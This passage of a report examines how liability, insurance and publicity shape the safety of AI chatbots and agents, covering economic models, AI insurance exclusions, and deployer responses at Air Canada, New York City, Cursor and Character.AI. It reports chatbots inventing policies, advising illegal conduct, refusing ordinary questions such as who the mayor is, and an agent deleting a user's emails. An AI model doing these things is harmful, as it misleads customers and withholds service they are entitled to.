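The airline may not be able to make the repair itself, because the fault may lie in a model it bought. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyses this situation with a game between one model provider and several competing deployers. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such accidents cost an agency its reputation or a penalty. The game has four steps:

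1. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell, and the market sets their prices.

For each unit it sells, an agency has costs of

*a* + *b*/*N*^*β*,

where *N* is the effective amount of safety training from the provider and the agency together. The first term, *a*, covers production costs and any accidents that even perfect training would not prevent. The second is the cost of preventable accidents, which falls as training increases, at a speed that depends on *β*. Higher fines for accidents raise *b*. If *β* is 1 and the agencies do some of the training themselves, a fourfold increase in *b* doubles the total training and halves the preventable accidents.

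In the basic version, only the agencies pay for accidents, but the provider still has a reason to invest because agencies will pay more for a safer model. The provider may invest too little, because bargaining gives it only part of the value it creates. Competition, though, generally makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because lower accident costs help an agency win business from its rivals. If the provider does more training, the agencies do less, but the total amount of training never falls.

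Tsoy then makes the provider liable as well, adding an unpreventable cost *a*ₚ and a preventable cost *b*ₚ. Safety spending now depends on

(1 − *a* − *a*ₚ − *w*) × (*b* + *b*ₚ),

where *w* is the cost of running the model and 1 is the most a customer would pay for the first unit. The second bracket is the direct effect: larger preventable penalties make training more worthwhile. The first bracket is the profit margin. Liability for accidents that nobody can prevent reduces it, so the agencies sell less and safety training pays off on fewer sales.

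If provider liability raises the preventable penalty by half, safety spending falls under Tsoy's formula only when the unpreventable penalty takes more than a third of the margin. Provider liability therefore looks most useful for faults that training can fix. If hallucinations prove very hard to remove, provider liability will mostly make chatbots more expensive. Some firms would then stop using them, which reduces harm only if whatever replaces them makes fewer mistakes.

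If the law instead shifts part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider, the total stays the same. In Tsoy's model, so do safety spending and everyone's profits, because the provider charges higher fees. If the airline's model provider had to pay the C$20,300 in claims, it would add about that much to its bill, and the C$500,000 repair would be as unattractive as before. An indemnity has much the same effect, except that the deployer pays after a claim instead of in advance.

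This depends on what the companies can bargain over. In Tsoy's version with provider liability, the provider and each agency can agree on both the fee and the agency's safety training. A small shop on standard terms can't negotiate over safety, and its provider may not know how carefully it tests its agent. If the provider charges careful and careless shops the same fee, moving liability to the provider could weaken the shops' incentive to be careful. It could also strengthen the provider's incentive to make its model safer, if shops can't tell which model is safer and so wouldn't have paid extra for it.

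Tsoy argues that competition between providers lowers fees but not safety spending, as long as switching providers is costly. Deployers that use an open-weight model, which they can download and run themselves, generally end up with less safety training in total because they lose the benefit of the provider's investment.

Tsoy also considers minimum safety standards. In an earlier model with a single deployer, weak regulation could reduce safety, but Tsoy does not find this effect when deployers compete. A very strict standard could still drive the provider out of the market or lead deployers not to use AI.

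The model covers only smaller errors that more training steadily reduces, not catastrophic risks. Tsoy also assumes that regulators enforce safety rules perfectly. In the airline example, 199 out of 200 misled customers never file a claim, so making the provider jointly liable would add little unless it also led more of them to file.

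## What insurers add to or take from the incentive

A firm that expects to pay for its agent's failures can buy liability insurance, which covers its legal costs and the damages it owes, up to a limit. Insurance gives the firm less reason to be careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. But the insurer bears most of the loss, so it has a reason to make the firm careful. It can charge a careless firm more, require safeguards, audit the firm or refuse to insure it.

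A hypothetical software company has an agent with a 2% chance each year of deleting a client's records, for which the company would owe $5 million. Having an employee approve every deletion would cost $30,000 a year and halve the risk. Without insurance, the approvals would save the company an average of $50,000 a year, which is more than they cost. If the company has a policy that makes it pay the first $500,000 of each loss (the deductible), the approvals save it only $5,000 a year, and the insurer saves the other $45,000. If the premium is $120,000 with or without the approvals, the company will drop them. A premium discount of about 21% would be enough to make them worth keeping.

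Insurance hardly affects the loss on a single coat, because $200 will normally fall below the deductible. If the shop's agent makes the same false promise to 500 customers, the promises could count as 500 small losses that the shop pays itself or as one $100,000 loss that the insurer mostly pays, depending on the policy's wording.

### What ordinary business policies cover

The basic business policy in the United States, commercial general liability, covers bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Moffatt's loss from an overpriced ticket was none of these. Purely financial losses usually come under professional liability policies or, for technology companies, errors and omissions policies. According to the law firm Fenwick, such policies historically covered AI implicitly, so a policy for software errors could cover an AI system's errors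 without mentioning AI.

Insurers call this silent cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that it made up more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026. It is bad for safety because the insurer pays for failures without having asked about the agent, so a careful firm gets no discount. Many insurers also seem to overestimate how well their customers manage AI risk. Nearly half the respondents to a survey of the Lloyd's insurance market in London thought their policyholders managed it adequately, but only one in five businesses in a Deloitte survey had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

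Insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes a broad one that removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. One Insurance Services Office *Exclusion* (2025), for product policies, removes cover for bodily injury and property damage, and another *Exclusion* (2025) removes it only for personal and advertising injury. The forms define generative AI as a trained system that can create content such as text or code, which would include most chatbots and agents. *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that commercial insurers have moved from discussing such exclusions to using them.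 Three American insurers, WR Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance, have filed their own versions. State regulators have approved more than 80% of the AI exclusions that insurers have submitted.

If a shop's policy has the broad exclusion and its agent tells a customer to mix two cleaning products, the shop itself has to pay if the fumes injure her. That restores the shop's incentive to test the agent, provided it has the money. But no insurer will inspect the agent, and the customer may get nothing if the shop goes bankrupt.

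PropertyCasualty360's *General Liability Endorsements* (2025) describes another new exclusion, for punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. A firm with this exclusion must pay those damages itself. Cyber policies, by contrast, can cover regulators' fines. For the airline with the misleading chatbot, a large enough expected fine justified a repair that customers' claims did not. If an insurer covered the fine and charged the same premium whether or not the airline made the repair, the fine would no longer give the airline an incentive to make it.

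### Cover designed for AI

A few specialist insurers now sell AI cover. Some add it to an existing policy, often with a lower limit for AI losses. Others sell separate policies for hallucinations, data leaks, intellectual property infringement and reputational damage, with limits of up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues call these products expensive, hard to get and often narrow, but quote no prices. They think the largest companies will need ten to a hundred times as much cover.

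An insurer could require certification before it sells a policy. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company maintains a standard for agents called AIUC-1. To qualify, a firm must use specific safeguards against hallucinations, such as filters that check whether sources support an answer. Its agent must also reach set scores in quarterly tests by outsiders. The better-known ISO 42001 requires firms to define and document how they verify their systems, but it lets them choose the methods and does not mention hallucinations.

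Trout and colleagues want reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, to encourage certification and perhaps make it a minimum requirement for cover. An insurer might refuse a claim if the firm had let its certificate lapse, which would give the firm a reason to maintain its safeguards after buying the policy. Trout and two co-authors disclose in the paper that they work for the company behind AIUC-1. Their preference for detailed, frequently updated standards may be right, but it favours their employer's product.

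### What an insurer needs to know

Trout and colleagues propose pricing an agent roughly like this:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin).

Severity is the cost of a failure, probability is the chance of a failure per use, and exposure is how much the firm uses the agent. The next two factors adjust for the system's safeguards and the riskiness of the industry. Accumulation adds a charge for the risk that one fault will hit many policyholders at once.

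In an example with invented numbers, an agent has a million conversations a year, one in 100,000 goes wrong, and each failure costs $2,000, so the expected annual loss is $20,000. If the firm works in finance (a factor of 1.5), and the insurer adds 25% for accumulation and wants a 20% margin, the premium is about $46,900. Safeguards that earned a factor of 0.8 would cut it to $37,500. But if the insurer measured the probability of failure by testing the agent with its safeguards on, a further discount would count them twice.

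Insurers lack good data for most of these terms. Public databases of AI incidents rarely say what an incident cost, and many lawsuits end in private settlements. Agents can also fail unnoticed, since a plausible wrong answer does not cause a crash. Firms have detailed logs of their own agents' failures but little reason to share them, especially the near misses. Insurers tend to keep their claims data private because they hope to price more accurately than competitors.

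Even good records would soon be out of date, because the tasks that agents can complete alone are quickly getting longer. Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to rely more on testing. Insurers would estimate how often an agent fails by testing its performance under realistic conditions, and how bad a failure could be by red teaming, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave. They could also measure exposure from actual usage, perhaps with data from the model provider, instead of guessing it from the firm's revenue.

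Insurers could also demand controls. An underwriter might ask which actions the agent can take without approval, how often employees overrule it, and whether the firm can restore an earlier version. It might also require the "rule of two", under which an agent may do at most two of three risky things: process input from untrusted sources, see private data, and make important changes or communicate externally. A shop's returns agent that reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and pays refunds does all three. The shop could comply by having an employee approve the refunds.

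Such requirements would make agents easier to control, but an insurer that asks for more than its competitors may lose customers. Discounts also have to be large enough to make precautions worthwhile. Cyber insurers offer up to 25% for excellent security. A 25% discount would take $30,000 off the software company's premium, just enough to justify the approvals.

Trout and colleagues also recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by the underlying model, including its hallucinations. Three model providers supply more than 80% of the business market, so a flaw in one model could produce claims from thousands of policyholders. To apply the exclusion, an insurer might have to rerun the customer's question on the model without the shop's instructions to find out which caused the error. A shop with such a policy would be uninsured for faults it can't fix, and its contract with the provider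 would usually prevent it from recovering those losses from the provider. The shop could use the agent less or switch models, but its insurer would have little reason to press the provider for a better model.

### What happened in cyber insurance

Cyber insurers, who cover losses from hacking and data breaches, have faced similar problems for about three decades. They started with yearly questionnaires, which applicants often answered wrongly. Many now scan customers' systems throughout the year and have broadly agreed on minimum protections, such as a second login step after the password. Trout and colleagues think insurers could have reduced the 2020 and 2021 surge in ransomware if they had agreed on these protections earlier.

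Some evidence suggests that insurers helped make firms safer. A survey of German businesses found that insured firms' cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy rose by 250%. The best-performing American cyber insurers also pay out a much smaller share of their premiums in claims than the rest. But careful firms may be more likely to buy insurance, and a successful insurer may just be good at choosing safe customers, which does not make anyone safer. Shauhin Talesh studied the industry through interviews, observation and its documents, and found that insurers' risk-management services made policyholders look responsible without improving their security much.

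One reason may be that insurers and policyholders often went to lawyers before engineers. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2022) report in *Do the Legal Rules Governing the Confidentiality of Cyber Incident Response Undermine Cybersecurity?* that by 2022, businesses that suspected a cyberattack increasingly called a lawyer before a security company or their insurer. Insurers had encouraged this because early breaches mostly exposed personal data and lawsuits were among the largest costs, so they brought in lawyers early to limit those costs. They kept doing so for ransomware, where lawsuits were less common. One investigator said many of the emergency numbers on cyber policies went straight to a law firm.

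The lawyers could also keep the investigation secret. American law lets companies withhold from the other side some communications with their lawyers, and documents prepared for an expected lawsuit. If a lawyer hires the security company, its findings may be protected too. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by the same three researchers, is based on 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others between 2020 and 2022. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. Discouraging reports became more common after courts refused in 2020 and 2021 to protect reports on breaches at Capital One and Rutter's, a chain of convenience stores. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups".

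Lawyers worried particularly about written recommendations. One imagined investigators suggesting nine improvements, the client making three, and a later attack succeeding because the client hadn't made one of the other six. The written list would then help prove negligence. Lawyers were more willing to commission a report when the firm had been well protected, so the firms with the most to learn were the least likely to get one. Investigators said that without a report, it was harder for technical staff to get money for repairs or to check a year later whether anyone had made them.

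Insurers almost never received written findings, even though they often paid for the investigation. Lawyers feared that sharing documents might end the documents' legal protection and that an insurer might use them to deny the claim, so they usually answered the insurer's factual questions by phone. As a result, insurers couldn't easily learn which security measures had failed or which justified a discount.

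Many of the lawyers thought spoken advice was enough and pointed out that investigators' first theories are often wrong. In Dark Reading's *Breach Response Shift*, a lawyer for an incident-response company argued that complicated privacy and reporting laws make it natural for lawyers to lead. Schwarcz and his co-authors acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common these practices are or exactly what causes them. The study also doesn't measure whether firms without reports suffered more attacks. But so many people on different sides described the same practices that the problem is hard to dismiss.

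Insurers appear to have helped make anaesthesia safer. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, American anaesthetists and their insurers began pooling confidential claims files to find out what was hurting patients. Doctors who adopted the resulting practices got 15–25% off their premiums. Trout and colleagues report that deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and that the project is widely seen as a major reason. Other improvements in medicine presumably helped too.

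AI insurers could end up in either position. Trout and colleagues argue that firms can share data on AI failures more easily than data on cyberattacks, because hallucination rates do not help hackers or reveal personal information. But data on failures could still help a claimant. Yao wants courts to use an agent's log as the main evidence of who was responsible for a failure, so the log an insurer needs to understand an accident may also cause the policyholder to lose the case. A firm with a log as damaging as the one in IMDA's fitness-class example may not want to report the failure.

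Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting incident investigations whether or not a lawyer runs them, while requiring firms to disclose specific technical evidence. Firms could then investigate candidly without hiding the facts that show whether they had been careful. Trout and colleagues also want governments to require disclosure of severe AI incidents.

### When insurance makes a firm safer

If a firm can pay for all the harm it is liable for, a perfectly priced policy only restores the incentive that insurance removed. The software company would have paid for approvals without insurance, and a suitable premium discount leads it to pay for them when insured.

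Insurance can improve on that if the insurer knows more about preventing failures than the firm does. A small firm may not know which safeguards work, while an insurer with a thousand such customers could find out from their claims. Insurance can also help if the firm is judgment-proof. If the software company had only $1 million, it could not lose more than that, so the approvals would save it $10,000 a year, less than they cost, and it would skip them. If its clients insisted on $5 million of cover, the company would have to pay premiums based on the whole loss, and a discount for using the approvals could make them worthwhile.

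Insurance mainly spreads losses among policyholders if the insurer can't see the safeguards, doesn't adjust the premium for them, or finds that lawyers reduce claims more cheaply than engineers do. Even a well-informed insurer has reason to prevent only the harm it may have to pay for. An insurer that took over the airline's C$20,300 a year in claims would have no reason to demand the C$500,000 repair.

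The policy limit has a similar effect on very large losses. An insurer with a $50 million limit pays the same for a $10 billion disaster as for a $50 million one. For this reason, some proposals would require much larger cover or copy the nuclear industry's shared insurance schemes.

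## What businesses changed in their chatbots and agents

In theory, a firm repairs its chatbot if the repair costs less than the claims, fines and lost customers it prevents. Most of what is known about how firms actually responded to failures comes from news reports and changes to their websites. Air Canada is a natural first example because it knew about its chatbot's error a year before it lost the Moffatt case.

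### Air Canada

The airline told Moffatt on 8 February 2023 that it had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The following month, its chief information officer, Mel Crocker, told the *Globe and Mail* that the chatbot had begun as an AI "experiment". Belanger writes in *Air Canada must honor refund policy invented by airline's chatbot* that the airline first used it for simple requests, such as checking after a snowstorm whether another flight had a free seat, and hoped to move on to harder ones. Crocker said the initial investment was much more than it cost to pay people to answer simple questions, but the airline expected automation to save money eventually.

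It isn't clear whether Air Canada corrected the chatbot's answer about bereavement fares. When Belanger visited the airline's website in February 2024, shortly after the ruling, there appeared to be no chatbot. Air Canada said it would comply with the ruling, but did not respond when asked whether it still used the chatbot. It may have removed the chatbot because of the ruling or the bad press, or months earlier for some other reason.

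It's also unclear whether Air Canada has a customer chatbot in December 2026, but the airline is clearly still interested in AI. In June its chief digital officer, Firas Al Osman, told a travel conference that he was moving away from separate AI "use cases" because they produce narrow fixes, according to Skift's *Why Air Canada’s Digital Officer Is Done With AI ‘Use Cases’* (2026). At another conference in September, the vice president for customer experience, Tom Stevens, talked about working out what passengers need before they ask (Falconer, 2026, *Air Canada targets more proactive, personalised passenger experience with AI*). In October, *Air Canada adds $30 fee for phone bookings* (Morneau, 2026) reported that passengers who book through the call centre will pay $30 each, as the airline steers customers towards its "digital tools".

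### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot in autumn 2023 to explain the city's rules to business owners. On 29 March 2024, the news organisations The Markup and THE CITY reported that it was advising businesses to break the law. It told them, for example, that they could take a share of their workers' tips and refuse cash.

New York City rewrote the warning on the chatbot's page within four days. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online and promised to fix it. The city later improved some answers and appeared to restrict which questions the chatbot would answer, but in March 2025 it expanded the chatbot's scope from business rules to city services in general.

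The next mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and said it cost around half a million dollars. It had been taken down by 4 February. Mamdani wanted savings to help close a $12 billion budget gap, but a spokesperson told The Markup that someone on his transition team had seen the press reports and suggested the chatbot as a possible cut (*Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot*, 2026). The reporting seems to have helped end the chatbot, though this took almost two years and a change of mayor.

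The Markup's articles mention no lawsuit over the chatbot's advice. At a panel in March 2024, Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, alluded to the Air Canada case and said, "That can't happen to government." He also said the chatbot had earned users' trust. Knowing about the case had evidently not led the city to catch the chatbot's wrong answers about tips and cash.

### Cursor

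Anysphere makes Cursor, an AI assistant for programmers. In April 2025, Cursor logged some customers out when they switched between devices. When they wrote to customer support, an AI system called "Sam" replied by email that this was expected under a new login policy, but no such policy existed.

Sharon Goldman (2025) reports in *A customer support AI went rogue* that the story spread among programmers within days and that some said they had cancelled their subscriptions. Michael Truell, one of the company's founders, apologised on Reddit. According to eWeek, a security update had caused the logouts, and the company has since fixed the problem and started labelling AI-written support replies.

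Neither account mentions a legal claim. Cursor's customers could cancel easily, and many of them used the forums where the story appeared, so the company had good reason to respond quickly. A customer who has already paid for a non-refundable flight has less influence over the airline.

### Teenagers and companion chatbots

Character Technologies changed its app, Character.AI, three times in just over a year. In October 2024, on the day Megan Garcia sued over her son's death, the company added measures to stop chatbots from having sexual conversations with minors, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. Other new features responded to words related to suicide. The company's blog post about the update did not mention the death, but its message of condolence linked to the post, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot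 conversations*. In December 2024, the company released more safety features days after parents filed another lawsuit (Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit*, 2024).

In the third and much larger change, the company announced on 29 October 2025 that users under 18 would lose access to open-ended chats by 25 November. They could still use characters to make videos and stories. Until the cutoff, the company limited their chats to two hours a day at first, then gradually less. SiliconANGLE (2025) estimated that the app would lose about 10% of its 20 million users as a result of the ban.

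The company explained that news reports and regulators had raised questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". Its first two rounds of changes had themselves consisted largely of content controls. It did not give the lawsuits as a reason, but *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that several were pending and that the FTC was asking seven companies, including Character Technologies and OpenAI, how their chatbots affect children.

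On the day the Raine family sued in August 2025, OpenAI announced that it would add parental controls to ChatGPT. It released them about a month later. A parent can link an account to a teenager's, set hours when the teenager can't use ChatGPT, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. Meta announced parental controls after Reuters obtained internal guidelines that allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta disputed the report. According to Nolan, Meta's controls let parents block AI characters and see summaries of the topics their children discuss with AI.

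### Warnings

The quickest change a company can make is to tell users that a machine is answering and may be wrong. New York City's chatbot carried a mild warning before the press reports. Afterwards, the city called it "a beta product" and told users to check its answers against the links provided and not to treat them as legal or professional advice. When a reporter then asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it said yes, contradicting the warning on the web page.

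Cursor's label shows customers who wrote the reply. It would have helped someone who believed Sam was an employee with inside knowledge of the login policy, but it doesn't show whether a policy is real. DeepSeek's Italian banner has the same limitation, since it looks the same above correct and false answers.

Some notices address liability more than accuracy. The Government of Canada's *Terms of use for the Passport Virtual Assistant* (2025) state that the government is not liable for use of the assistant and that anyone who uses it agrees to this, but they don't tell travellers which answers to check. Companies have a reason to copy such notices, since legal experts told the *Vancouver Sun* that Air Canada might have won if its chatbot had warned customers that its information could be wrong.

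How much a warning helps depends on how many people check the chatbot's answers. In the report the FTC cited, more than 90% of AI answers were accepted unchecked. If the same were true of the 5,000 customers misled by the hypothetical airline's chatbot, fewer than 500 would discover the error. A warning would have to raise that number to 2,500 to protect as many customers as the C$500,000 repair. That seems unlikely, although people may check more carefully when a flight depends on the answer. New York eventually required visitors to accept its chatbot's limitations before using it, but their acceptance doesn't show that they checked its answers.

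### Withdrawal and narrower scope

Removing a chatbot ends its errors, but whether customers are better off depends on what they use instead. For New Yorkers, that is the city's ordinary website.

A deployer can also keep the chatbot and restrict what it discusses. The deployer can put the restriction in the model's instructions, have a second program screen each question before it reaches the model, or filter the answers, as the clinic in Hamm did. With any of these methods, a forbidden question may get through because the customer phrases it unusually, and the chatbot may refuse questions it should answer.

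The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes a city review in which New York's chatbot gave no answer to 23 of 48 questions it should have answered, including who the mayor was. It replied to some questions about rubbish collection and business licences that its knowledge was "limited to New York City government topics", although both are city government topics. The auditors do not say whether the city's earlier restrictions caused this, but a badly drawn restriction would produce the same pattern. These refusals are safer than telling a restaurant to take its waiters' tips, and they are also less likely to lead to a claim, so a deployer that worries only about liability may accept too many of them.

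Character Technologies restricted the app by age instead of topic, so the restriction depends on its age checks. While the company was preparing the ban, the Welsh government noted in its guide for schools, on Hwb, that users entered their own date of birth and could easily lie. The company promised a new age-verification system. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called the ban a "good first step" but told Nolan that the company had not explained how the checks would work or what would happen to teenagers who suddenly lost a chatbot they depended on emotionally. She also objected that the company had left the features that create this dependence in place for adults. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported similar doubts, though child-safety advocates praised the move. The age limit took effect, according to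 Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety.

OpenAI's parental controls have a similar gap. They don't protect a teenager whose parents never link the accounts or who opens a second account.

### Answers tied to approved text

A deployer can make its agent answer from documents that employees have checked. Software searches the documents for passages relevant to the customer's question and adds them to the model's prompt, with an instruction to rely on them. For the clothing shop, the prompt would contain the thirty-day rule whenever a customer asked about returns, so the model would be less likely to guess. The Government of Canada expects to launch a service called AI Answers in the 2026–27 financial year. It will answer questions from information already on government websites.

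New York's experience suggests that having a chatbot search source pages for its answers may bring only modest gains. The city had promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages", but its chatbot still got basic employment law wrong. The search may find the wrong passage or none, in which case the model may fall back on what it learned in training. The model may also misread the right passage, particularly if the rule has exceptions. A deployer that knows the source can at least check the answer against it more easily, and a second program can do some of that checking before the customer sees the answer.

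A stricter design lets the model choose among answers written by employees but not write its own. The model then can't invent a policy, but it can still pick the wrong answer, and the written answers can themselves be wrong. Crocker described Air Canada's chatbot as AI, but according to the report Sookman cites, it was not built with AI. If that report is correct, the airline's mistake was probably a wrong or outdated script, and stricter control over the model would not have helped Moffatt.

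### Approval limits and handover to staff

Every failure so far was something a chatbot said, so these cases don't show how deployers respond when an agent takes a harmful action. Amr Awadallah, whose company Vectara sells tools to guard against hallucinations, told Goldman in 2025 that businesses liked the idea of agents that act on their own but were "extremely worried" about a hallucination combined with a destructive action. He has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, some firms responded to the risk in advance by not deploying such agents.

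Firms that do deploy agents can limit what their agents may do without approval. Suppose the clothing shop lets its agent refund up to $100 and sends larger requests to an employee. The payment software should enforce this limit, because a model can fail to follow an instruction in its prompt. The Meta researcher's agent could not have deleted her emails if the email software had required her confirmation before deleting anything.

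An employee would now see the request for the $200 coat refund before the shop paid it. But the agent could wrongly pay 300 refunds of $80, or $24,000 in total, without exceeding the limit, so the shop also needs a cap on the total. Employees can also become careless, especially if nearly every request they see is fine. And the limit doesn't stop the agent from promising the customer her $200. She could then post the coat, and the shop could still owe her the money. Air Canada's chatbot couldn't make payments, but it still cost the airline money.

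In a handover, an employee takes over the conversation. The deployer can set this to happen when the customer asks for a person, the conversation turns to a sensitive subject, or the system's confidence in its answer is low. The last trigger misses wrong answers given with high confidence, which are typical of hallucinations such as an invented login policy.

Handover also needs employees who are available and can solve the problem. Melanie Warrick, a Cursor customer, told Goldman that support sent her the same canned and probably AI-generated reply several times without fixing an error. She stopped using the product. Goldman also quotes Amiram Shachar, the head of a security company, as saying that the payments firm Klarna reversed its plan to replace all its human customer-service agents after complaints about its chatbot's hallucinations. Shachar is an outsider, so his account is not strong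 evidence that errors caused Klarna's reversal.

### Logs and tests

Deployers can't judge any of the other changes without logs and tests, though logs and tests don't prevent errors by themselves. New York kept weekly reports on its chatbot, and the resulting dispute with its auditors shows that the figures depend heavily on who does the counting.

The city told the auditors that the chatbot was consistently more than 95% accurate. The auditors found that the city had divided by the number of prompts it had "recorded" instead of the number of questions users asked. When divided by the number of questions asked, accuracy in August 2025 ranged from 84.8% to 92.7%. The city's figure also left out responses that it had classified as having "room for improvement".

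The two sides disagreed even more about user feedback. In July and August 2025, 70 people pressed a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and 50 of them were unhappy. The auditors reported this as 71% negative. The city put negative feedback at around 2.25% of all responses, which is roughly the same 50 complaints divided by the 2,200 questions asked in those months. Neither number is a good measure of accuracy, because annoyed users may be more likely to press a button and users who believe a false answer have no reason to complain.

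The auditors also tested the chatbot themselves. They asked about disposing of business rubbish and got a refusal, then asked again and got a detailed answer. A question about summer camps for a "5 year old kid" worked, but one about a "kid 5 year old" did not. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" also changed the response. The city's August report recorded no inconsistent responses. Officials replied that generative AI isn't always consistent, which is true and a good reason to test it repeatedly. If an answer is wrong one time in ten, a tester needs to ask 29 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the error.

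The auditors recommended structured attempts to make the chatbot fail. The city rejected the recommendation, saying it already did this, but gave the auditors only a one-page summary of a test from 2023. The city took the chatbot down about five weeks after the audit was published.

### Whether liability caused the changes

The changes that protect teenagers are the most likely to have come from legal pressure. Character Technologies and OpenAI both acted when families sued, and Character Technologies cited regulators when it banned open-ended chats. The timing suggests a link, but a change announced on the day of a lawsuit is weaker evidence than it looks. A company can hardly design and test a safety feature in a day, so it must have started before the lawsuit became public. It may have seen the lawsuit coming, or it may have planned the feature anyway and announced it when the news was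 worst. None of these companies had lost at trial when they made the changes.

For ordinary wrong answers, publicity and lost customers seem to have mattered at least as much as legal costs. The C$812.02 that Air Canada owed Moffatt was trivial for an airline, and neither Cursor nor New York appears to have faced a claim. The effect of legal pressure is clearer at the clinic in Hamm, which restricted its chatbot after a complaint and before any court had ruled.

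Deployers also made the cheaper changes first. New York rewrote its warning in four days but took 22 months to remove the chatbot. Character Technologies added filters as soon as Garcia sued, but took another year to give up a tenth of its users. This pattern is roughly what the economic model predicts for firms that expect to pay for only part of the harm.

It is harder to tell whether the changes reduced errors. None of these companies appears to have published comparable error rates from before and after its redesign, and New York's 2025 figures have no comparable counterpart from early 2024. Models were also improving during this period, so a chatbot might make fewer mistakes after a lawsuit because its deployer had installed a newer model.

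A deployer could test whether a new design reduces errors by running the old and new designs on the same model, randomly assigning customers to each, and having employees check a sample of the answers. If the old design is wrong 10% of the time and the new one 5%, the deployer would need to check about 435 conversations for each design to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. New York's chatbot received more than enough questions for that in a month. But the hypothetical airline's chatbot misleads only one customer in 200, and to detect that a repair had halved this rate, the airline would need to check about 9,400 conversations for each design. An airline could afford to check that many, but the clothing shop may not have that many conversations in a year.

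## Whether product liability has made consumer products safer

Researchers know more about how lawsuits affect the safety of older products than that of AI agents. American courts made it easier to sue manufacturers in the 1960s and 1970s, and lawsuits over planes, cars and vaccines then multiplied. Economists have found little sign that these products became safer as a result. The evidence that liability improves safety is stronger for hospitals and medical devices.

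### Why the effect is hard to measure

Accidents were becoming rarer long before product liability lawsuits multiplied. Viscusi (2012), in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, notes that American road deaths per 100 million miles fell from 21.65 in 1923 to 1.33 in 2008. Anyone who credits lawsuits with the later part of that fall has to show that it would not have happened without them.

Customers and regulators also put pressure on manufacturers. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) gives examples of customers doing so. Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% in 1982 after seven people died from contaminated capsules. Audi's American sales fell by 69% after reports that its cars accelerated by themselves, although the cars may not have been at fault. A dangerous product often attracts lawsuits, bad press and a government investigation at about the same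 time, so it is hard to tell which made the manufacturer change the product.

Liability can also make users less careful. A pilot who expects compensation after a crash has a little less reason to get the plane inspected. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) describes an ideal experiment that would randomly assign which manufacturers pay for accidents and, separately, which customers receive compensation. Nobody can run that experiment, but a law Congress passed in 1994 on small planes approximated half of it.

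### Planes, cars and vaccines

Shavell's model explains why liability should make firms more careful, but he and Polinsky doubt that liability makes much difference for many widely sold products. They argue that it should be credited only with safety that customers and regulators would not have obtained without it. Carmakers were already fitting electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, because buyers wanted it, so the threat of a lawsuit could add little incentive.

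Polinsky and Shavell first consider a study by George Priest, who found that the growth in lawsuits had no visible effect on accident rates in the 1970s and 1980s. Priest counted accidents of all kinds, whether or not a product caused them, so he could easily have missed a small effect. If defective products cause 5% of accidents and lawsuits prevent a fifth of those, total accidents fall by only 1%. Polinsky and Shavell accept this limitation and call the study "suggestive", then turn to three products.

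Small-plane manufacturers' spending on liability claims and legal defence rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. Robert Martin found that the fatal accident rate fell more slowly from 1970 to 1989 than it had from 1950 to 1969, before strict liability. Andrew Craig also found no sign that the extra lawsuits had made flying safer. The slower fall is weak evidence against liability, though, because progress often slows once manufacturers have made the easiest improvements.

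John Graham tested whether growth in lawsuits over car safety reduced road deaths between 1950 and 1988, and found no detectable effect. He also studied five safety problems in detail, including the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, which could explode in a crash. Manufacturers responded mainly to regulators and to fears for their reputation. Ford modified the tanks of older Pintos even though this might have looked like an admission of guilt. Graham concluded that liability had not been necessary for any of the improvements but had probably hastened some of them.

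Manufacturers of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus faced an average of two lawsuits a year from 1978 to 1980 and 217 a year from 1985 to 1987. Richard Manning found that the vaccine stayed essentially the same.

Lawsuits are also expensive. For every dollar that victims of product accidents receive, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal costs. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that for many widely sold products, the costs of liability probably exceed its benefits.

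### The dispute over these studies

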